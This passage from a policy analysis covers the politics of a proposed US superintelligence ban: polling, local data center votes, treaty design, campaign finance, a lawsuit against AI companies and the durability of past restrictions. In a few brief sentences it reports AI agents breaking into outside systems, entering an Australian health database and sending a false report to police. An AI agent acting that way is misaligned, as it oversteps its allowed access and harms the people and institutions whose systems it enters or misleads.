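| Associated Press and NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Bores's group, September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Speed of AI development | Half said too fast |
| Gallup | – | AI data centers in the respondent's area | 70% opposed, nearly half strongly |
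| Politico | – | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds said at least "moderate" |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Building superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe; 5% wanted fast, unregulated development |

The institute's question comes closest to a ban, but its wording makes agreement easy. People could give the same answer whether they expect proof of safety next year or never. The question also did not ask respondents to weigh a ban's downsides. Pollsters could ask half their sample whether Congress should ban superintelligence, and the other half whether it should do so even if retirement savings fell or China refused to join. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the industry's main arguments reduce support.

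In the AP–NORC poll, which no campaign group commissioned, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is moving too fast. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points overall and larger for each party, so the Republican majority is uncertain. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and slightly fewer than half wanted the same for competing with China. But according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to care about China and economic growth. They may therefore be easier to turn against a ban.

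Voters can agree on an issue without making it a priority. Those in the poll for Bores's group ranked AI last of 13 issues, although the group would have liked to find the opposite. In another poll in October, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote.

A large majority in favor of a ban can carry less weight than a small opposition if few supporters vote on the issue. Suppose 64,000 of a district's 100,000 voters favor a ban and 20,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a representative who backs the ban gains 640 votes and loses 1,000. The opponents might include construction workers and people with a lot of money in AI shares, who would quickly notice their losses from a ban.

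Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet, so both have a reason to compete on the issue. In the AP–NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A party that took up a popular restriction might win over some of that last group. But distrust of both parties could also hurt a bill that gives a federal department sweeping powers.

### The data center votes

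In November 2026 voters approved nearly every local measure against data centers. Giella counts 46 victories out of 47, while CNBC, as Political Wire reported, counted 41 measures in 10 states. The counts may differ because one includes related questions on zoning or taxes. Capital B, a news organization, wrote that voters in nearly 40 towns had rejected projects, and one town can vote on two measures. It found that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. With a single defeat, opponents won about 98% of the measures on either count.

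Measures tend to reach the ballot in towns where opposition is already strong, because someone usually has to organize a petition or persuade a council first. Gallup's 70% is therefore a better guide to national opinion than the votes in these towns. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win.

Sanders called the votes "an unmistakable message" to Congress when he asked it to ban superintelligence. But residents mostly object to electricity bills, water use, noise and air pollution. A data center that runs a customer service chatbot can cause all of these problems, and a narrow ban would leave it open, so the ban wouldn't help a neighbor who objects only to the noise. Other residents might fear superintelligence but welcome a local data center that pays for a new school.

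If 70% of Americans oppose a local data center and 64% want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, then between 34% and 64% hold both views (the minimum is 70 + 64 − 100 = 34). A pollster could measure the overlap by asking the same people both questions, and could then ask those who oppose data centers why.

According to Cappelletti, 53% of Americans are extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, and Democrats account for much of the increase. A campaign that relied on this concern could therefore make restrictions on AI look more partisan.

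The ballot campaigns may help a ban in other ways. They have given residents of both parties experience in defeating wealthy companies, and they have built up volunteers and mailing lists. By Mancur Olson's reasoning, such existing groups are valuable. Organizers would still have to persuade people who joined out of concern for their water supply to stay for a campaign about superintelligence.

### Republicans in Congress

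No Republican in Congress appears to have endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill. Roll Call and Cappelletti name none in their reports on its release. Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" in November, but said only that some Republicans might support it.

Several Republicans support other rules for AI, usually with a Democratic partner. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes most of these measures, and Common Dreams reports Mike Lawler's measure.

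| Republican | Democratic partner | What their bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Josh Hawley, Missouri | Richard Blumenthal | Create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran, Texas | Ted Lieu | Require a "kill switch" that a person can operate |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte, California | Lori Trahan | Require audits and incident reports, and let officials suspend dangerous models (the FRONTIER Act) |
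| Rep. Mike Lawler, New York | Josh Gottheimer | Have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for AI agents |

Hawley comes closest to Sanders's position. His bill with Blumenthal would also require the Energy Department to give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it looked likely to arrive. In September the two senators demanded a vote, writing that recent break-ins by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Hawley also opposed the 2025 moratorium, so supporters of a ban would have an obvious reason to approach him. But asking officials for options is a much smaller step than voting for a ban that carries prison sentences.

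Republican leaders gave these members little help. Mike Johnson, then the speaker, said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and sent the House home until after the election. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Solender points out that Congress now passes major bipartisan laws mostly after crises, such as the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A serious AI accident could therefore help the coalition more than another year of conferences would, if people agreed on its cause.

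### Where the coalition could split

The president would choose the secretary of the Department of Artificial Intelligence that Sanders and Casar propose. Progressives may not want Trump to make that choice, and conservatives who expect technology companies and liberal officials to silence them may not want a Democratic president to make it. A commission with members from each party might worry both sides less, though some conservatives would object even to that because they want less federal power. Bannon would at least accept regulation, since he told Nguyen that he was against "completely unregulated AI" under the control of a few executives.

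Criminal penalties could cause a similar split. Rand Paul helped to defeat the moratorium, but he has opposed new federal agencies and crimes throughout his career. The Daily Wire, which has a conservative readership, put the harshest punishment in its headline, *Bernie Sanders proposes AI superintelligence ban with corporate death penalty*. Sanders's office defends the prison terms by comparing them with those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. That comparison works for people who already think superintelligence is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, but they need the least persuading.

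The Future of Life Institute has a clearer answer for conservatives who worry that a ban would sacrifice AI's benefits. It says AI tools could bring unprecedented health and prosperity and that it wants to prohibit only superintelligence. Most Republicans could accept that distinction more easily in a bill that banned superintelligence alone. Sanders and Casar's bill also pauses other advanced AI, which makes the institute's answer harder to use in the bill's defense.

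The coalition's most serious disagreement is over China. Sanders wants to make a deal with China, while Bannon wants to deny it American chips and technology. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, which fought the moratorium, said everyone in the conservative movement agrees that "we need to beat China" (Associated Press, *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025).

Their policies are partly compatible. Sanders and Casar's bill lists export controls among the ways to pursue a worldwide ban, and stricter controls could slow China enough to make Americans less afraid of stopping. But a treaty needs inspections, and China would have little reason to admit inspectors from a country that was cutting off its access to technology no matter what China did. Bannon would also put off rules for American companies until the quarantine was in place.

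Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan was an "arch-conservative" and still negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The example supports his case, since in 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve Reagan's treaty on medium-range missiles, which let each side inspect the other's missile sites. But Reagan wanted the treaty, and conservative senators could trust a president of their own party to be tough on Moscow. Many Republicans who would reject a similar AI treaty from Sanders might accept one from Trump, but Trump still wants to win the race with China.

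## What advocates propose for overcoming the pressures

Advocates of strict limits have several plans for weakening opposition to a superintelligence ban, besides briefing legislators, backing friendly candidates and giving the public shares in AI companies. Some would reduce what companies and countries lose by accepting a ban. Others would give the public more power over the companies through campaign finance law, organized labor or the courts.

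### Writing the ban narrowly

A ban that let companies keep selling today's AI would threaten less of their income and give officials less reason to fear for investment. Greg Casar's "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement is one attempt at such a ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would keep current AI in use and allow specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

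Their agreement would set a much stricter limit on new models, prohibiting any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the agreement's limit. Companies could keep selling R1, but nobody could lawfully train another model with that much computation.

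*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also limit each update of an existing model to 10²³ operations. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their rated speed, would reach that limit in a little over two days. An update of that size might keep a chatbot useful, but it would probably not improve it enough each year for customers to pay more.

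The limits are this strict because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit could, in five years, produce a model that would take more than 200 times as much computing today. Leahy and Alfour write in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that training an equivalent now costs about $73. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research into better training methods, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

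A ban can also be narrowed by prohibiting only the finished system, but then someone has to recognize superintelligence before a company completes it. Casar's proposal falls somewhere between the two. When an interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, he pointed to his existing bill, according to Reason. That bill covers any capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. "Greatly" modifies only "accelerate," so the bill might cover a model that automated even a little research. A skinny bill that copied this wording could be almost as broad as the original.

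However narrow the wording, it will not win over a company whose main goal is superintelligence.

### Limits that wait for other countries

Many opponents of a ban fear that the United States would stop and China would not. Leahy and Alfour, who work at ControlAI, propose agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined. This condition would apply to limits on computing power and advanced models, which are useful for weapons and science, so a country would lose something by limiting them. Leahy and Alfour would have each country ban superintelligence without waiting for others, since they think no country gains from a system it cannot control.

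PauseAI, a campaign group, wants the United States to pause now but accepts that no country will risk its competitive advantage for long unless others pause too. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead start the American pause immediately and seek agreements afterward.

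A conditional law would also cause a smaller immediate fall in AI share prices. Suppose a ban would halve those prices if it took effect, but it takes effect only if China adopts an equivalent law. If investors put the chance of that at 10%, the shares should fall by about 5% when Congress passes the ban. Legislators could vote for it without causing a crash, though they would also have less to show worried voters.

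Earlier treaties show how much depends on who has to join.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals | Took effect in under 16 months |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 1997 | 55 countries, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions | Took effect in 2005 without the United States |
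| Comprehensive nuclear test ban, 1996 | All 44 countries on a list | Has never taken effect |

The test ban cannot take effect until every country on the list ratifies it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. An AI agreement could start with far fewer members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A treaty could therefore take effect once those two had joined, but either could block it by refusing to join.

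Someone also has to decide whether the condition has been met. If Congress left that decision to the president, a president who opposed the ban could refuse to certify that China had complied. Congress could instead have the ban take effect when a treaty enters into force, but a president would have to negotiate the treaty.

The condition is useful only if each country can detect cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that countries would keep acquiring computing power during a pause, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumed training would catch up. It calculates that a country six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader, compared with 12 months otherwise. Deterring that country would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses would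 make deterrence easier.

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would give each country 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a site that inspectors can visit. Countries outside the treaty could not own such clusters or make the chips, which would give them a reason to join. But inspectors would see inside American and Chinese companies' data centers, and the conservatives who want to cut China off from American technology are unlikely to welcome that.

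### Limiting political money

The Campaign Legal Center proposes reforms aimed at the companies' instrumental power, though it does not campaign for a ban on superintelligence. It wants stronger disclosure rules, tighter enforcement of the requirement that super PACs act independently of candidates, and an end to unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires.

An ordinary law would be enough to make nonprofits that pass money to super PACs disclose their donors. These include the nonprofit behind Public First, which supports stricter AI rules. But the bill would still need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, where a disclosure bill got 59 in September 2010.

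Better enforcement depends on the Federal Election Commission, which received the center's complaint about Leading the Future's affiliates in May. The commission has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Most enforcement decisions require four votes, so commissioners from either party can block a case by voting together.

Congress cannot end unlimited election spending by passing a law, because the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that the First Amendment protects independent election spending by corporations. A lower court soon applied the same reasoning to donations to groups that spend independently, which made super PACs possible. Reformers need either a reversal by the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment. An amendment normally takes two-thirds of both houses and then approval by 38 states. When the Senate voted on one in 2014, supporters got 54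 votes. The majorities in Congress needed for an amendment would already be large enough to override a president's veto of a superintelligence ban.

Some reformers hope that limiting donations to super PACs, rather than spending by them, will survive in court. Maine's voters approved a $5,000 limit in 2024, but a federal judge blocked it the following year.

It is also unclear whether spending limits would have helped advocates of AI regulation in 2026. Groups that want stricter rules outspent their opponents in congressional races, so a cap could have hurt those groups more. Companies also did better by lobbying governors and legislators than by spending on elections, and the center's main proposals would not affect most lobbying. The proposals' clearest benefit would be to remove the large reserves of money that may frighten legislators even when unspent.

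### Accidents and labor unrest

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that work on preventing AI accidents could make extinction more likely, because people who never see AI cause harm will not support a ban. They suggest that safety advocates might do better to let accidents happen and use them to demand an end to research on dangerous systems.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in *Philosophy of AI*, Sterri and Skjelbred accept that a ban needs some visible harm behind it but reject accidents as the means of achieving one. They doubt that it is permissible to raise the risk of serious harm to other people for a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. Accidents may also fail to bring about a ban, because companies can describe a small one as a fixable fault, a very large one might come too late, and a dangerous system might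 behave well until it is too powerful to stop.

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into outside systems, though nobody had let these accidents happen for political effect. The break-ins helped put superintelligence on the agenda in Congress, but they did not persuade skeptics such as Jerry Kaplan or produce anything close to a majority for a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on workers instead. They expect the strategy to work roughly like this:

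1. AI replaces workers quickly in many occupations, or workers come to expect that it will.
2. Unions, along with small businesses that AI threatens, turn against the technology.
3. Labor movements in different countries demand a worldwide freeze on frontier AI research.
4. Governments stop AI before it can threaten more jobs, which also prevents superintelligence.

Campaigning against AI job losses could counter both AI investment and industry lobbying. Officials who feared losing investment would also have to fear millions of unemployed voters, and unions can organize people who would not join a campaign about extinction.

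Using job losses to build support for a ban depends on those losses coming fast. If they came slowly, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that advocates may for now have reason to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labor protections or a universal basic income. They consider this ethically dubious but better than exploiting accidents, because society already lets firms replace workers with machines.

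Advocates also warn that mass unemployment could leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarians to power or raise the risk of war, and that dangerous systems might arrive before companies have automated many jobs. They expect automation to come first, because investors will want to see profitable products before paying for the next model. That argument is less reassuring when companies can raise tens of billions of dollars on expectations, as Anthropic did in November.

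The plan's reliance on secrecy is another weakness. Workers would have little reason to trust a movement that had helped to automate their jobs, so Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some advocates speed up automation while others organize the backlash. They concede that the plan, which they have published in a journal, could defeat itself if it became known.

Advocates can appeal to workers about the threat to their jobs without waiting for layoffs. Casar already does, saying of AI companies that "they are trying to get rid of a huge number of people's jobs", as Common Dreams reported. So far AI has eliminated too few jobs to show whether this appeal works, and only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union.

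Workers who organize may ask for something other than a ban on superintelligence. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won rules on how studios use AI, but none on what AI companies may build. An accountant losing work to an existing model gains nothing from a ban on a future one, and some construction union members build data centers. Sterri and Skjelbred recognize that rules on using AI would leave research free to continue. To push for a ban, unions would therefore have to look beyond their members' most immediate interest.

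### The November lawsuit

Some advocates have turned to the courts, which can order a company to stop without action by Congress. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Besides Public Citizen, the plaintiffs include the Alliance for Secure AI, which had not endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill.

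The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts prohibit unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing AGI or superintelligence. No statute specifically outlaws either practice, so the nonprofits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems.

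Advocates take much of their evidence from the AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also quotes a document Anthropic filed that week for its share sale, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks, so they will keep supplying such evidence. The complaint also lists past incidents of harm in which AI agents entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police.

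The plaintiffs have several hurdles to clear:

- **The right to sue.** Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.
- **Deference to legislators.** California courts can decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. The companies can point out that the state chose to regulate frontier AI in SB 53 and did not prohibit it.
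- **The cost of an early order.** A plaintiff who wants development stopped before the trial normally has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. A judge has discretion over the amount, but even one day of Google's or Meta's AI spending would be far beyond what a nonprofit could pay.

Structural power would also affect the last of these, since a judge would have to consider the same losses that worry legislators. A victory could also be short-lived, because companies could move development to another state, and Congress or California's legislature could change the law.

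Tobacco litigation offers an encouraging comparison. The US Senate killed a major tobacco bill in June 1998, but 46 states settled their lawsuits against the largest cigarette makers that November. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and accept limits on advertising, and the litigation exposed millions of pages of internal documents. However, the states sought to recover medical costs they had already paid, while the AI suit mostly concerns harm that has not happened. The settlement also left cigarettes legal. Even if the nonprofits lose, they might obtain documents that change how legislators see the danger.

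### Paying the losers

No prominent advocate of a ban appears to have proposed paying AI companies or their shareholders for what they would lose. The closest idea is to compensate countries. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the institute's proposal, Aaron Scher describes access to nuclear power as "compensation" for countries that gave up nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues would similarly offer countries that join their agreement security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

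Advocates have reasons to avoid the subject of compensating AI companies. People who think a company is risking everyone's lives do not want to reward it, and the outcry over a federal backstop in 2025 showed how voters might react. The Constitution probably does not require compensation either. In 1887 the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value when the state prohibited alcohol. A government that seized chips would have a weaker case for refusing to pay than one that only restricted their use.

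Paying could still be worthwhile if it persuaded opponents to stop fighting. Congress did something like this for tobacco farmers in 2004. Since the 1930s, the government had limited how much tobacco farmers could sell, and the right to sell it, called a quota, had become valuable property. Congress abolished the quotas and paid their owners $7 a pound and growers $3 a pound over ten years. A charge on tobacco manufacturers and importers covered the total of about $10 billion.

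Congress based the tobacco buyout payments on quotas from 2002, so nobody could claim more by acquiring quota after hearing about the buyout. An AI buyout would need a similar cutoff date, or companies would have a reason to buy more chips. In July 2004 the Senate voted to combine the tobacco buyout with regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, but the final law kept the payments and dropped the regulation, which took another five years to pass. Advocates who offered money in exchange for an AI ban would need to keep both in the same bill until it became law.

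Buying out the equipment that companies use to develop frontier AI would cost far more. Nobody publishes a full count of the chips, so the table gives two rough estimates. The first uses Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, or $31,250 each, and assumes that five developers each use the equivalent of a million H100s. The second uses the four largest spenders' planned investment for 2026. It assumes that 65% goes on servers and networking, as at Alphabet, and that half of this equipment is for development.

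| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | 5 × 1 million × $31,250 | $156 billion |
| Follow the spending | $730 billion × 0.65 × 0.5 | $237 billion |

Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The second leaves out equipment from earlier years, and both leave out buildings. But the government would not have to pay the full price, because companies could use many of the chips to run existing models. If the chips kept half their value, the cost would be $78 billion to $119 billion. Even paying the full $237 billion over ten years, like the tobacco payments, would take about 0.3% of federal spending each year.

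The government could afford to buy the equipment, but not to compensate investors for the profits they expected from it. If a ban halved the value of AI-related shares, their owners would lose about $15 trillion, more than 60 times the higher estimate of the buyout's cost. A buyout would therefore do little for shareholders. It could do more for lenders who had accepted chips as security, which would reduce the risk that a ban causes a financial crisis.

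The Montreal Protocol dealt with a much easier case. In 1990 its members created a fund to help developing countries replace CFCs. It started with $160 million for three years and would grow to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty, which both did within two years. Donors have since contributed more than $4 billion. The money paid for new equipment and methods in poorer countries, while the large chemical companies made up for lost CFC sales by selling substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could easily survive without them.

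Google and Microsoft somewhat resemble DuPont, since both have profitable businesses that do not need superintelligence. Under a ban, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rely on revenue from today's models and specialized tools, which have large sales but may not justify a company's current share price. CFC substitutes also did the same job as CFCs, whereas no permitted product could do everything investors expect of superintelligence.

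A post on Continuations, the blog of the venture capitalist Albert Wenger, argues that companies might not need to be paid to pause. If every developer slowed down together, spending on equipment would fall while sales of existing models kept growing, so revenue could catch up with spending. Companies that have spent beyond their available cash would welcome this. But chipmakers and builders would lose orders, and investors who had put in money expecting superintelligence would still be disappointed if the pause became permanent.

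Governments could get more for their money by paying AI researchers to work on something else. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI. Paying 10,000 of them $1 million a year would cost $10 billion a year. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its allies similarly paid for civilian research by former weapons scientists, partly to keep them from selling their knowledge abroad. Some AI researchers would refuse because they want to build superintelligence, and others could earn more by staying. But those who accepted would no longer depend on the industry for their income, so they would be freer to tell Congress what they thought of it.

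## Whether a ban would last once enacted

In the United States, the veto points that make a ban on superintelligence hard to pass would also protect it from repeal, but opponents could still weaken it in several other ways.

| Method | Who can use it | Possible effect on a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Congress, often inside a larger bill | The armed forces or a favored kind of research may continue |
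| Delay | Congress, or officials who miss deadlines | Inspections start years late |
| Weak funding | Either house, or 41 senators | The enforcing department cannot afford inspectors |
| Friendly appointments | The president and a Senate majority | An ally of the industry decides who gets a charter |
| Narrow interpretation | The department and the courts | Hardly any system counts as superintelligence |
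| Court challenge | Federal judges | Criminal provisions fall because their wording is too vague |
| Non-enforcement | The president | Prosecutors bring no cases |

Even a law passed by large majorities can go unenforced. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or leave the US market. The House passed the package containing it by 360 votes to 58 and the Senate by 79 to 18, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. Days later Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending the order until a deal closed a year later. Both majorities were big enough to override a veto, but Congress doesn't vote on whether a president enforces a law.

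### Patashnik on why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik, a political scientist, followed major American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He studied general-interest reforms, which benefit the public at large and take something away from organized groups. He found that they last when they break up the old interests and create new ones with a stake in the reform. His cases include:

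- **Airline deregulation (1978).** Congress ended government control of fares and routes, and later closed the agency responsible. Some old airlines went bankrupt, new ones started, and the survivors rebuilt their networks. Few companies then wanted the old system back.
- **Emissions trading (1990).** Power companies received permits to emit sulfur dioxide, which they could sell. Those that had bought permits or cleaner equipment would have lost money if Congress had ended the program.
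- **Tax reform (1986).** Congress closed many tax breaks and lowered rates. The groups that had lobbied for the breaks survived, and later Congresses granted new ones.
- **Farm subsidies (1996).** Congress replaced price-linked subsidies with fixed payments that were supposed to shrink. When crop prices fell, farmers were still organized, and Congress restored price-linked support in 2002.
- **Medicare coverage for very large bills (1988).** Wealthier retirees had to pay a new tax before most people had received any benefit. Congress repealed the law 17 months after it passed.

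The Medicare case is the most worrying one for supporters of a superintelligence ban, because the ban's costs would also come first. Kamarck, reviewing the book in *Reinventing Reform*, points out that leaders are often out of power by the time a reform produces results. A successful ban would never produce visible results, because its benefit would be the absence of a disaster.

*Kelman: How to sustain reforms* (2008) draws on a book to conclude that reforms are most likely to last if they change institutions or the way government makes policy. The European Union's AI Act changed both, yet legislators postponed a large part of it before that part took effect.

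### The delay of the EU's AI Act

The European Union took more than three years to pass the AI Act and about eight months to amend it. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staor border officials use to assess travelers. Makers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these duties were to start two years later, or three for AI built into products such as toys and lifts.

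Opponents used the interval to seek a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). According to the IAPP, Poland had already suggested a pause, the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, and a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple was lobbying for leniency. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, answered that "there is no grace period, there is no pause".

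By November the Commission was considering changes to the AI Act under pressure from large technology companies and the US government, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan (2025) summarized in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included the delay. Friedrich Merz, Germany's chancellor, promised business leaders he would try to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket", as Bracy reported in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

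The European Parliament approved changes to the EU's AI Act in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). National governments agreed on 29 June. The amending law took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the Act's first duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
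|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, such as manipulative AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Prohibition on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up enforcement authorities. Besides giving companies more time, the amended Act no longer applies directly to machinery, a change that a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre links to requests from Siemens and ASML. The Commission must instead write comparable safety requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

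The delay also exempts some products indefinitely. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new start date can keep selling that model afterward without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The exemption will therefore cover stand-alone systems launched during the extra 16 months, to which the requirements would have applied under the original timetable.

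Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, argued in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) that lobbying caused the changes. According to The Good Lobby (2026), they examined eight proposals across the wider package, which also covers privacy law, and found seven close to the positions of large technology companies. This similarity does not prove that lobbying was decisive, because the missing standards were a real problem. The industry also did not get everything it wanted, and the trade association CCIA called the postponement the "bare minimum".

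The parts of the EU AI Act most like a superintelligence ban held up best. Legislators kept the existing prohibitions, added new ones, and refused to halt the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the requirement that makers of the most advanced models address risks including loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Prohibitions can take effect without certifiers or detailed technical standards, so opponents had less reason to ask for a delay.

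The European case also shows when veto points fail to protect a law. Members of Parliament who supported the Act could have tried to block the delay, but companies would then have faced duties without the standards that explained how to meet them. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had warned in 2025 that the Act could lose momentum if it was delayed for long. He accepted this delay and secured the new prohibition. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, argues that Brussels only gained time. If she is right, the dispute will return before December 2027.

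### The pause on virus research

Gain-of-function research gives viruses new abilities, sometimes dangerous ones, to study them. In work made public in 2011, two groups enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. The outcry led to a year-long moratorium on such research (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). A series of accidents at federal laboratories followed in 2014. One laboratory exposed workers to anthrax and sent out a deadly flu virus by mistake, and officials found forgotten vials of smallpox in a freezer (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2018).

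On 17 October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause cut off money for 21 studies, according to Discover. The National Institutes of Health, which funded the work, made exceptions for ten of them over the next three years.

The NIH also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 it ruled that the pause did not cover work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which it funded through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. It required researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses in that work were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have become it. The episode still shows how much a pause depends on the officials who interpret it.

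The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when it published a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) explains that this procedure was a condition for lifting the pause. A panel of independent experts assesses proposals involving viruses likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the procedure but said important questions remained, such as how to publish dangerous findings. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years.

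The pause did little to weaken the groups with a stake in the research or to create new groups with a stake in the pause. Scientists kept their laboratories and skills, expected to resume their work, and had colleagues throughout the NIH. Nobody's income depended on the pause. Officials could also end it without asking Congress, because it was an executive decision and not a statute.

The pandemic then created public support for restrictions, because many voters suspect that research caused Covid-19, though nobody has established that it did. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function work and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. They missed the deadline. A government can therefore restore a restriction years after dropping it, but supporters of a superintelligence ban cannot count on that chance, since a company might build superintelligence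 during a single lapse.

### Who would gain from keeping the Sanders–Casar ban

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill would leave much of the existing industry in place. After its pause ended, OpenAI and Google could hold charters, employ the same researchers and run the same data centers. A ban that disrupts the industry less is easier to pass but leaves its opponents stronger afterward. They would also gain more from undoing it over time, because training methods keep improving, which would widen the gap between the most capable system they could build and the one they could legally sell.

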